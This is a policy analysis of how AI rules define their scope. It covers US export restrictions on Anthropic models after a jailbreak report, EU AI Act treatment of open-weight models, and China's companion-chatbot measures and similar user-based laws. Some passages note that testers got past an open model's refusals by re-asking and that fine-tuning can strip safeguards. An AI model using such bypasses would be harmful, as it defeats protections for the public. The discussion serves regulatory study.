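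Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

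Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. But an outsider with the demonstration could check its main factual claim, that other models could do the same thing.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways of deciding which models to restrict. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that it couldn't already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Restricting one of several equally capable models hurts American companies and their allies a lot and denies an adversary very little. But nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

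Commerce didn't announce which approach it was using. The incremental-risk approach suits export control better, because a foreign buyer who is refused one model can switch to another. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a consistent capability-based approach would have restricted that model too, but it stayed available. Hoefer thinks officials may drift toward the capability-based approach anyway, because it is much easier to administer. They only have to test the model under review, instead of knowing what every other model can do.

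### Does answering a prompt export anything?

When a person in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Commerce's order relied on the view that giving this person access counts as exporting the model. For 17 years, BIS had given cloud companies advice that implied such access was not an export.

In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity isn't subject to the export rules because the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If the customer puts controlled data on a foreign server, only the customer can be the exporter, as Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) explains.

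BIS applied the same reasoning in 2011 to deemed exports, where the worry was that a cloud provider's foreign technicians might see customers' controlled data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) concluded that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider, though they covered only a few situations.

The third opinion covers the case closest to a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered online stores whose customers run an application in the cloud without downloading it, and again found no export by the provider. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought this completed BIS's guidance on how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without a licence. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists BIS's conditions: the foreign user must not be able to download the software, and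 must not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

Harvard Law Review's essay reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release. Potential access to technology isn't a release either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. But the essay accepts that letting a foreign Anthropic employee work directly with the weights is probably a release.

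Commerce could answer that a user can take what is valuable in the weights without seeing them. A foreign laboratory could copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the essay points out that the regulations exclude the machine-readable version of a program that customers receive from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the human-readable source code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot one.

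Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. If a model gave a foreign user the technical details needed to build a controlled item, those details could be controlled technology, and the user would have received them. This is a better legal argument, and it is consistent with BIS's condition that remote users must not receive controlled technology. However, it only supports requiring a licence for particular answers. Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole, so it restricted help with writing a cover letter as well as help with breaking into a network.

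Under the rules in force in June 2026, sending weights abroad was an export, and ordinary use of a model through an API most likely wasn't. No court has confirmed this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because Canadian developers on its team, working from Canada, had lost the model they relied on. It argued, among other claims, that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models came back, so the judge never ruled on the question. A restriction that lasts a few weeks can do a lot of damage and end before a court can decide whether it was legal.

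### New powers over remote access

Congress has considered giving BIS the power it claimed. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The bill would let BIS control remote use of an item where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. In June, the bill's sponsor also tried to attach a version of it to a larger bill. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* contains that version, which defines remote access broadly enough to include negligent access by a foreign person over a network. The House-passed bill still hadn't passed the Senate in mid-November,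 according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That counts against the claim that BIS already had the power in June, though not conclusively, since legislatures sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

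BIS went ahead without the bill. Its new rule, effective 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million on BIS's scale of chip performance, equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule breaks with the 2009 opinion by restricting what a cloud company can do for its customers, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of it.

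The rule is mostly about chips. According to Holland & Knight, a chip exporter may have to consider whether a data centre's customer is providing AI models to a Chinese company, so the rule indirectly affects the supply of models. But it doesn't set a general standard for when a developer needs a licence to let foreigners use a model. After the June letters, the Mayer Brown lawyers had suggested that BIS could set one by identifying the technical features that worried it and publishing them in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know what to expect.

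Without such a standard, the possibility of another letter gives the government leverage over developers. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward for the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That reply, from the official in charge of those tools, supports Conner's argument that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to other developers.

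### Who is covered, on paper and in practice

The table compares the two American controls on closed models. It assumes that BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091, that the model was trained with enough compute to be covered, and that Commerce was right to treat access as an export.

| What happens | Licence under ECCN 4E091? | Licence under the 12 June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Ohio uses the model through an API | No | No |
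| A Canadian in Toronto uses it through an API | No, since the weights don't move | Yes |
| A French student in Boston uses it through an API | No | Yes |
| A US citizen uses it while in Paris | No | Probably, since the letter covered every foreign destination |
| The developer copies the weights to a server in Japan | Yes, unless an exception applied | Yes |

The user in Ohio needs no licence under either rule, however dangerous the model is. An export control leaves her free to ask the model for help breaking into her local hospital's network, while the student in Boston needs a licence to get help with an essay. This is a very poor place to draw the line in a law meant to protect the American public from a model's abilities, but a reasonable one in a law meant to keep technology from foreign armies.

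Anthropic's shutdown had the opposite result because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. An IP address suggests a user's location but not her nationality. A business customer may employ foreigners without telling its AI supplier, and when a company builds its own product on an API, the developer doesn't deal directly with the people who use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies after the shutdown to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality. Checking hundreds of millions of people would take time and require them to hand over identity documents, and a foreign spy could still use an American's account.

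An export control protects against domestic misuse only to the extent that the developer cannot tell American users from foreign ones, however dangerous the model is. A developer that cannot tell them apart at all must block everyone, which protects against domestic misuse but also prevents all legitimate use. As its identity checks improve, it can restore access to Americans, and the protection against domestic misuse disappears.

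The exemption of 26 June avoided the sorting problem by listing organisations instead of people. A developer can easily check whether a customer is on a list, and can then ignore the nationality of the customer's staff. Under the letter, an unlisted American company needed no licence for its American employees, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved organisations. For those four days, American companies' access to the model therefore depended in practice on an export document.

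### Licences without safety evaluations

An export licence concerns who receives an item, so officials could approve an untested model for a trusted buyer or refuse to license a thoroughly tested one to a buyer in China. When Lutnick exempted the listed organisations in June, he wrote that Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Axios reported that it wasn't clear how the government's concerns about the jailbreak had been resolved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no published standard specifies which results lead to which restrictions.

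A lawmaker could fix part of this by making a safety evaluation a condition of the export licence. Most commercial developers want foreign customers, so they would have to run the evaluation, and the results would be just as useful at home. But a developer could release its model to Americans before testing it, and a company that served only American customers, or used its model only internally, would never have to test it.

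The United States also promotes AI exports through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, but the programme doesn't fill the gap. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects, for example by helping to arrange finance. Under the order, each package must include measures for the security of its models and comply with export control law. The security measures protect models against theft and tampering, but they don't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The order doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities or report the results, although the Commerce Department could ask for such tests when it chooses between proposals.

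The EU's AI Act has the reverse gap, since it regulates AI that reaches the European market but largely leaves exports uncovered. Its duties depend on whether people in the EU can get the system or use its output, not on where the developer is based. Suppose a German company builds a tool for screening job applicants and sells it only in Brazil, and none of the tool's results come back to Europe. Under the text of the Act, the company has no duties as the tool's provider. If it sold the same tool in Munich, it would have to manage the tool's risks and document how it works. The same reasoning exempts a general-purpose model that its developer offers only outside the EU.

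In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that would have stopped companies based in the EU from selling systems abroad for practices the Act bans, such as some kinds of social scoring. The negotiators left that provision out of the final law, so a European company can build a system for export that it couldn't legally sell at home, unless the EU's separate export rules, which cover some surveillance technology, prevent the sale.

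## Scope by open or closed release

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day. It could do this because the weights were on its own servers. If it had published them, other people would have had copies that neither the company nor the government could have recalled.

### What publication changes

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, close an offender's account, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. The institute's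 testers hardly needed to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from China, because it only occasionally refused to help with a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, and found that it resisted some attacks better than similar models did. But CAISI added that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists clever prompts.

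Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company. A business can build on it without worrying that the developer will change or retire it. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

Three facts support lighter duties for open models. Outsiders can test the model themselves, so they rely less on the developer's paperwork. Small companies can use it to compete without spending billions on training. After release, the developer can't supervise users or withdraw the model, so a law that required either would in effect ban publication.

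The features of open release also support heavier duties. A developer can restrict a closed model the day after finding it dangerous, but with an open model, testing before publication is the last chance to prevent the harm. Nobody will be supervising the open model's users later, which is another reason to check it first.

The two arguments concern different duties, so they conflict less than they seem to. A lawmaker could require open developers to do more testing before publication, but less documentation and no monitoring of users. The tests should include a version of the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone may be able to make one. Openness lets outsiders test a model but doesn't ensure that anyone will, and they can only start after the weights are released, so the developer's tests are still necessary.

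### The EU's open-source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of qualifying open models don't have to keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build the model into products. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

Two duties remain: adopting a policy for complying with copyright law and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

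The exemption applies only if the release licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines sort common licence terms as follows.

| Term or practice | Can the model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| The developer verifies users for security, without unfair discrimination | Yes |
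| The licence bans uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, in a proportionate way | Yes |
| Only research or non-commercial use is allowed | No |
| Companies need another licence above a certain number of monthly users | No |
| Academics use the model free, but businesses pay | No |

The Commission also considers how the developer makes money from the model. A developer loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own website and users must pay or view advertisements to use it. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. The developer may sell optional support contracts and premium versions as long as the model itself stays free. It must also publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture, and information about its capabilities and limitations.

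An open-weight model can therefore fail the test. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026 under its own licence. According to TechInformed, the licence permits use, modification and distribution, but some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above certain user or revenue levels must also carry its branding. The branding rule resembles a requirement to give credit, which the Commission allows. But the separate agreement looks much more like the special commercial licences that the Commission rejects, so K3 probably doesn't qualify.

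That result doesn't measure how dangerous K3 is, because a model doesn't become safer when its developer stops charging hosting companies. Although the licence test is a reasonable way to decide which developers deserve less paperwork, it would be a poor way to decide which models need safety tests.

### When an open model poses systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must meet all the Act's requirements for such models, whatever the release licence allows. Since the Act requires safety evaluation only for systemic-risk models, it requires the same evaluations of an open model as of an equivalent closed one.

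But the Act presumes systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and some capable open models fall below that threshold. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Weights | Released | Estimated training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
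| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

All three open models clearly outscore GPT-4 and are roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the uncertainty in the scores. The EU presumes that both closed models pose systemic risk but doesn't presume this of any of the open ones. Unless the Commission designates such an open model individually, its developer doesn't have to evaluate its safety or, if the licence qualifies, keep test results for the authorities.

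### Open models in American rules

California's SB 53 doesn't distinguish open from closed release in defining which developers and models it covers. A covered developer must publish a transparency report whether it releases a model through an API or as a download. The only difference is that a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, a requirement that no longer applies once the developer has published them.

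Equal treatment of open and closed models has had little practical effect, because SB 53's training-compute threshold is about 17 times Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Incident reporting could also fail for an open model above the threshold, because the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the developer may never find out that someone has misused a downloaded copy.

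By contrast, ECCN 4E091, the unenforced export control on model weights, covered only closed models. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks. Its examples of the benefits included small groups' research on defences against cyberattacks and small companies' use of open models to build many of the leading translation apps.

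Under this exclusion, a developer that wanted to send its most advanced weights to one Brazilian company needed a licence, which BIS would by default refuse, but it could publish the same weights to the whole world without one. BIS had justified its strict licensing partly by warning that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently, which is also true of a group that downloads them. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain published weights. That is a good reason not to require licences for later copies, but it doesn't justify exempting the first publication. The exemption made sense only while open models were much less dangerous, and BIS said it would keep monitoring whether that changed.

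The White House's 2026 framework for reviewing models before release also leaves out open models, according to unnamed sources who described it to Axios after White House briefings. They said the text states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. The text is unpublished, so outsiders can't check the wording.

Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't settle when the exclusion would begin for an American company that plans to publish a very capable model. Every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, so the exclusion might apply during development or only from the day of publication. If it applies during development, the company could leave the framework's scope by announcing that it will publish, and officials would have no claim to review a release that nobody can reverse. This matters little while the review is voluntary, but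 a mandatory rule with the same definition would reward developers for choosing the irreversible option.

In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who also analysed the June export letters, defended the exclusion. He said the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen because it relies on companies cooperating before release. That is a good reason to exclude Chinese developers, who have little incentive to volunteer, but it doesn't explain why American open developers should be left out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exclusion might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

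The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models. One would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Either might reduce American businesses' use of these models, but neither would remove copies that people had already downloaded.

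### Who answers for a modified copy

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's download site remains its provider, and the site does not become one. A person who downloads and modifies the model usually has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, because under the Commission's indicative test, they become a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Anyone who meets that test by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

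A compute threshold is a poor way to identify the modifications that matter most for safety. Suppose a developer publishes a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and someone then uses 10^20 operations to train it to stop refusing questions about weapons. That is 1/100,000 of the threshold for becoming a provider, so the modifier apparently does not have to evaluate the modified copy's safety, even though it is more dangerous than the original.

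The European Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly alters a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, since the compute test is only a guide to whether a change does so. But the modifier may be anonymous, or may be outside the EU and never offer the copy there. The guidelines also say that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This implies that the developer should consider smaller modifications, such as the removal of safeguards, in its assessment before release.

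Responsibility can differ when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API rather than a downloaded copy. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. With an API, the developer still holds the weights, so it may count as the modifier even though the customer chose the training data. The customer controls the weights of a downloaded copy.

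A developer can also shift responsibility through the licence. If the licence clearly excludes use and distribution in the EU, but a European company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A ten-person start-up could then have to provide documentation for a model it didn't train and knows little about. It probably couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU doesn't give everyone the rights the exemption requires.

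American rules mostly don't cover companies that modify existing models. Under New York's RAISE Act, for example, ordinary fine-tuning of a downloaded model doesn't make a company a frontier developer. Export classification ECCN 4E091 also exempted lightly retrained open models. The explanation BIS published with the rule set the limit for added training at 2 × 10^25 operations or higher, though other accounts give half that figure.

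### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models lagged the frontier in general abilities by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its index and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations.

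This test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher outright. Epoch's estimate may still be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

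For hacking skills alone, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks have no defenders.

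UK AISI found that the lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch found that it averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025 and had since widened slightly. Both could be right, since they measured different abilities over different periods. Neither result suggests that open models lag by years.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. One run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

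### What the lag means for a closed-only rule

Suppose a developer gives a closed model with new hacking skills to officials on 1 September, to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. If an open model matches it four to seven months after the public release, that model would arrive between March and June, and anyone could download it. No one would have to review the open model, and its users could remove any safeguards.

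Reviewing only closed models still gives the partners five to eight months to find and repair flaws in their software before the open model arrives. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. But time to prepare is much less useful against a new pathogen, and for that danger a rule that covers only closed models delays wide access without preventing it.

The lag is an average from past releases, so a regulator can't use it to predict when a particular ability will spread. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had seen. If open models followed with the same lag, they would match those two between August and November. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was still significantly below the newest frontier models. UK AISI cautions that its earlier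 results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the April jumps.

A regulator could use reviews of closed models as a warning about open ones. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, open models may be only months behind, so the regulator could require open-model developers in its jurisdiction to test for that ability before publishing new weights. For models published elsewhere, the government could only test the weights after release and use whatever time remains to prepare.

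## Scope by the channel that reaches users

How much harm a model does depends partly on who can reach it and in what setting. Suppose a small model runs a companion app with 20 million users, and something the app writes seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, or 200 people. At the same rate, a far larger model that 2,000 engineers use at work would seriously harm one person every 50 years, yet a compute threshold might cover only the larger model.

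A rule can base its scope on the distribution channel, the route by which a model reaches its users. This works for harms that add up across ordinary users, such as emotional dependence or bad medical advice. It works much less well for rare, catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help one skilled person attack a power grid is dangerous almost regardless of how many other people use it.

One model can reach people through several channels at once, and the audience, the safeguards and the company in charge differ between them even when the weights are identical. The developer may run a public chatbot, where it sees the conversations and can set an age limit. It may also sell API access to another company, which serves users through its own app. Employers may buy the model as business software, and a government may buy it for officials. An app store may carry the developer's chatbot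 and dozens of apps built on the API.

### China's test of service to the public

China has the most complete set of channel rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train a very large model for its own research without any duty under the measures, while a start-up has duties as soon as it puts a small model on a public website.

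A company that supplies the service through an API is still a provider under the measures, so letting other companies build the apps does not alone exempt a developer. The measures do not specify whether selling API access only to businesses counts as a service to the public.

The duty to assess safety covers fewer services than the measures as a whole. A draft from April 2023 required a security assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the final version, issued that July, requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Providers of those services must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures don't define the quoted phrase, but it suggests concern about what people read and whether they organise. A specialised chemistry model with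 a few hundred users could fall outside it, even if the model gave dangerous answers.

### Companion services and their user numbers

A second set of Chinese measures took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service bots, work assistants, and education or research tools if they don't involve that kind of interaction.

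China's interim measures on anthropomorphic interactive AI services list several events that each require a safety assessment and a report to the provincial internet regulator, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). One is reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The registered-user threshold covers an app that 1.2 million people have signed up for, even if only 60,000 still use it each month. The monthly threshold is low for China, at about one in 5,000 of the country's more than 515 million generative AI users, a total that SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from Chinese press coverage.

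Providers below these thresholds also need an assessment when they launch a companion service, add a companion feature to an existing product, or use new technology that changes the service significantly. An app with 500 users needs an assessment at launch, and another if it grows to 100,000 monthly users. The second assessment is useful because it can draw on evidence that didn't exist at launch. Providers have to report how many users they have, how old those users are, how long they spend on the service, and how the service responds to users in crisis.

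Other duties apply at any size. Providers can't offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $15,000 in serious cases, or $30,000 if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a popular app far more.

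The measures also make app stores check whether companion apps have completed their assessments and filings. A store that finds a violation must refuse to list the app, post a warning, or suspend or remove it. This helps a regulator that would struggle to find every small app, since developers submit their apps to the stores. The store has to check that an assessment exists, but the text doesn't clearly require it to judge the assessment's quality. A companion that people use through a website or a talking toy may never pass through a store.

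Foreign services are another weak point. Under the 2023 measures, the national regulator can have other bodies take technical steps against foreign services that break the rules. The companion measures don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't cover them. A foreign companion app in a Chinese store would be a hard case, because the store's duty to check has no stated exception for foreign apps.

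### The EU's 45 million test

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and is separate from the AI Act. Its strictest duties apply once the Commission designates an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust the user threshold if the population changes by 5% or more, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

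On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to get this status. The announcement, reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can search the web for answers. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, users' well-being, elections and public security. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that an outside auditor must check the service every year and that fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

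The designation is based on the number of people who use ChatGPT to search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million such users a month for the six months to September 2026, about four times the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a search engine counts only people who submit a query and see the results on its own interface. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce without triggering a web search isn't counted.

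That doesn't affect whether ChatGPT is above the threshold, but it could matter a great deal for other products. If a companion app had 60 million EU users but no web search and no way for users to publish anything, it would be neither a search engine nor a platform, and the 45 million test wouldn't apply to it.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that a chatbot can count as a search engine even without web access, because it meets the same need by answering questions on any subject from what it learned from the internet in training. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, but the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", and a model answering from its weights isn't searching any websites. The paper's argument about platforms is easier to fit to the text. ChatGPT lets people build customised versions,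 called custom GPTs, which gives it some features of a platform, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

The Commission may be able to examine ordinary chat anyway. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that OpenAI must assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems", and that the chat function is arguably one of these, though it leaves the question open. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects the makers of other assistants with web search to study the decision closely, since the test depends on what a service does.

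A user threshold also takes effect late. The DSA uses a six-month average, so a service that grows steadily from 10 million users in the first month to 80 million in the sixth reaches an average of 45 million only when it has 80 million. Designation then takes more time. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million EU users over the six months to September 2025, but the Commission designated it eleven months after that period ended, and the extra duties begin four months after designation. China's launch trigger avoids this delay, but it also requires assessments from services that hardly anyone will use.

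A DSA risk assessment examines how a service affects its users and society, but it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act's rules on systemic-risk models cover the underlying model. OpenAI may have to comply with both laws.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, applies to one type of product, the companion chatbot. The law defines this as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It sets no minimum for users, revenue or training compute.

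As enacted, the law requires the operator to have a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The operator must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, it must also report to the state each year how often it referred users to crisis services. These rules provide useful information about a companion service, but they wouldn't show whether the underlying model can help someone write malware.

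*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft companion measures with the New York and California laws. It finds that the American laws let users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft aims to build social values into the design. California's protections for minors go somewhat further than that description suggests, but the broad contrast holds.

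A definition based on what a chatbot can do may cover a general assistant that its maker never advertised as a friend. SB 243 limits this by excluding bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. The word "only" is hard to apply because users decide what they talk about. A lonely customer can start confiding in a shop's help bot every night without the shop intending or noticing it.

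### The government as a customer

A government can also set safety conditions when it buys AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to US federal agencies. M-25-21 requires an agency to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for agency decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet such requirements.

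The memoranda place duties on agencies. A vendor takes on duties only by signing a contract, so a company that doesn't sell to the government has none, however many people use its chatbot. But the government can get things from vendors that would be hard to impose by law, because it can refuse to buy.

The conditions in government contracts need not concern safety. Memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The conditions also depend on how the agency plans to use the system. A test of whether a model sorts benefit claims correctly is little evidence of how the same model behaves when a teenager uses it on a phone. The developer may also sell the government a different version from the one it offers the public.

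M-25-22 leaves out common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as a word processor, so agencies don't have to review every piece of office software. But as suppliers put general-purpose models into ordinary programs, officials may use a powerful model through a product that the AI purchasing rules don't cover.

### Users behind another company's product

Counting users by service can miss the reach of a widely used model. Suppose a developer's own search chatbot has 30 million monthly users in the EU, and 20 other companies each use its model in a search assistant with 5 million users. The services together have 130 million users, but none reaches the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

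Adding the figures together wouldn't give the right answer either. If everyone who used the assistants also used the chatbot, the true number of people could be as low as 30 million. To measure the overlap, the companies would have to compare their users' identities. The Commission's 2023 guidance tells a provider to avoid counting the same person twice where possible, but adds that the DSA doesn't give the provider grounds for tracking people to do so. A lawmaker could instead measure a model's reach by counting API requests, which developers already record for billing, although one busy customer can send more requests than thousands of occasional users.

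China's companion measures have a milder version of this problem. If 30 companion apps share a model and each has 40,000 monthly users, the model reaches up to 1.2 million people while every app stays below 100,000 monthly users. Each app still needs an assessment at launch. But if the shared model tends to encourage dependence, the evidence will be spread over 30 companies, perhaps in different provinces, and each will see only a few cases.

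### The developer and the app maker

An app maker and the company that supplies its model know different things. The app maker writes the character's personality, chooses the audience and sees when users are in distress. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and can retrain it. If a duty falls on only one of them, that company will have to answer questions it can't answer. China's companion measures, for instance, require the service provider's assessment to cover how training data is handled, but a three-person company that rents a model through an API may know nothing about that.

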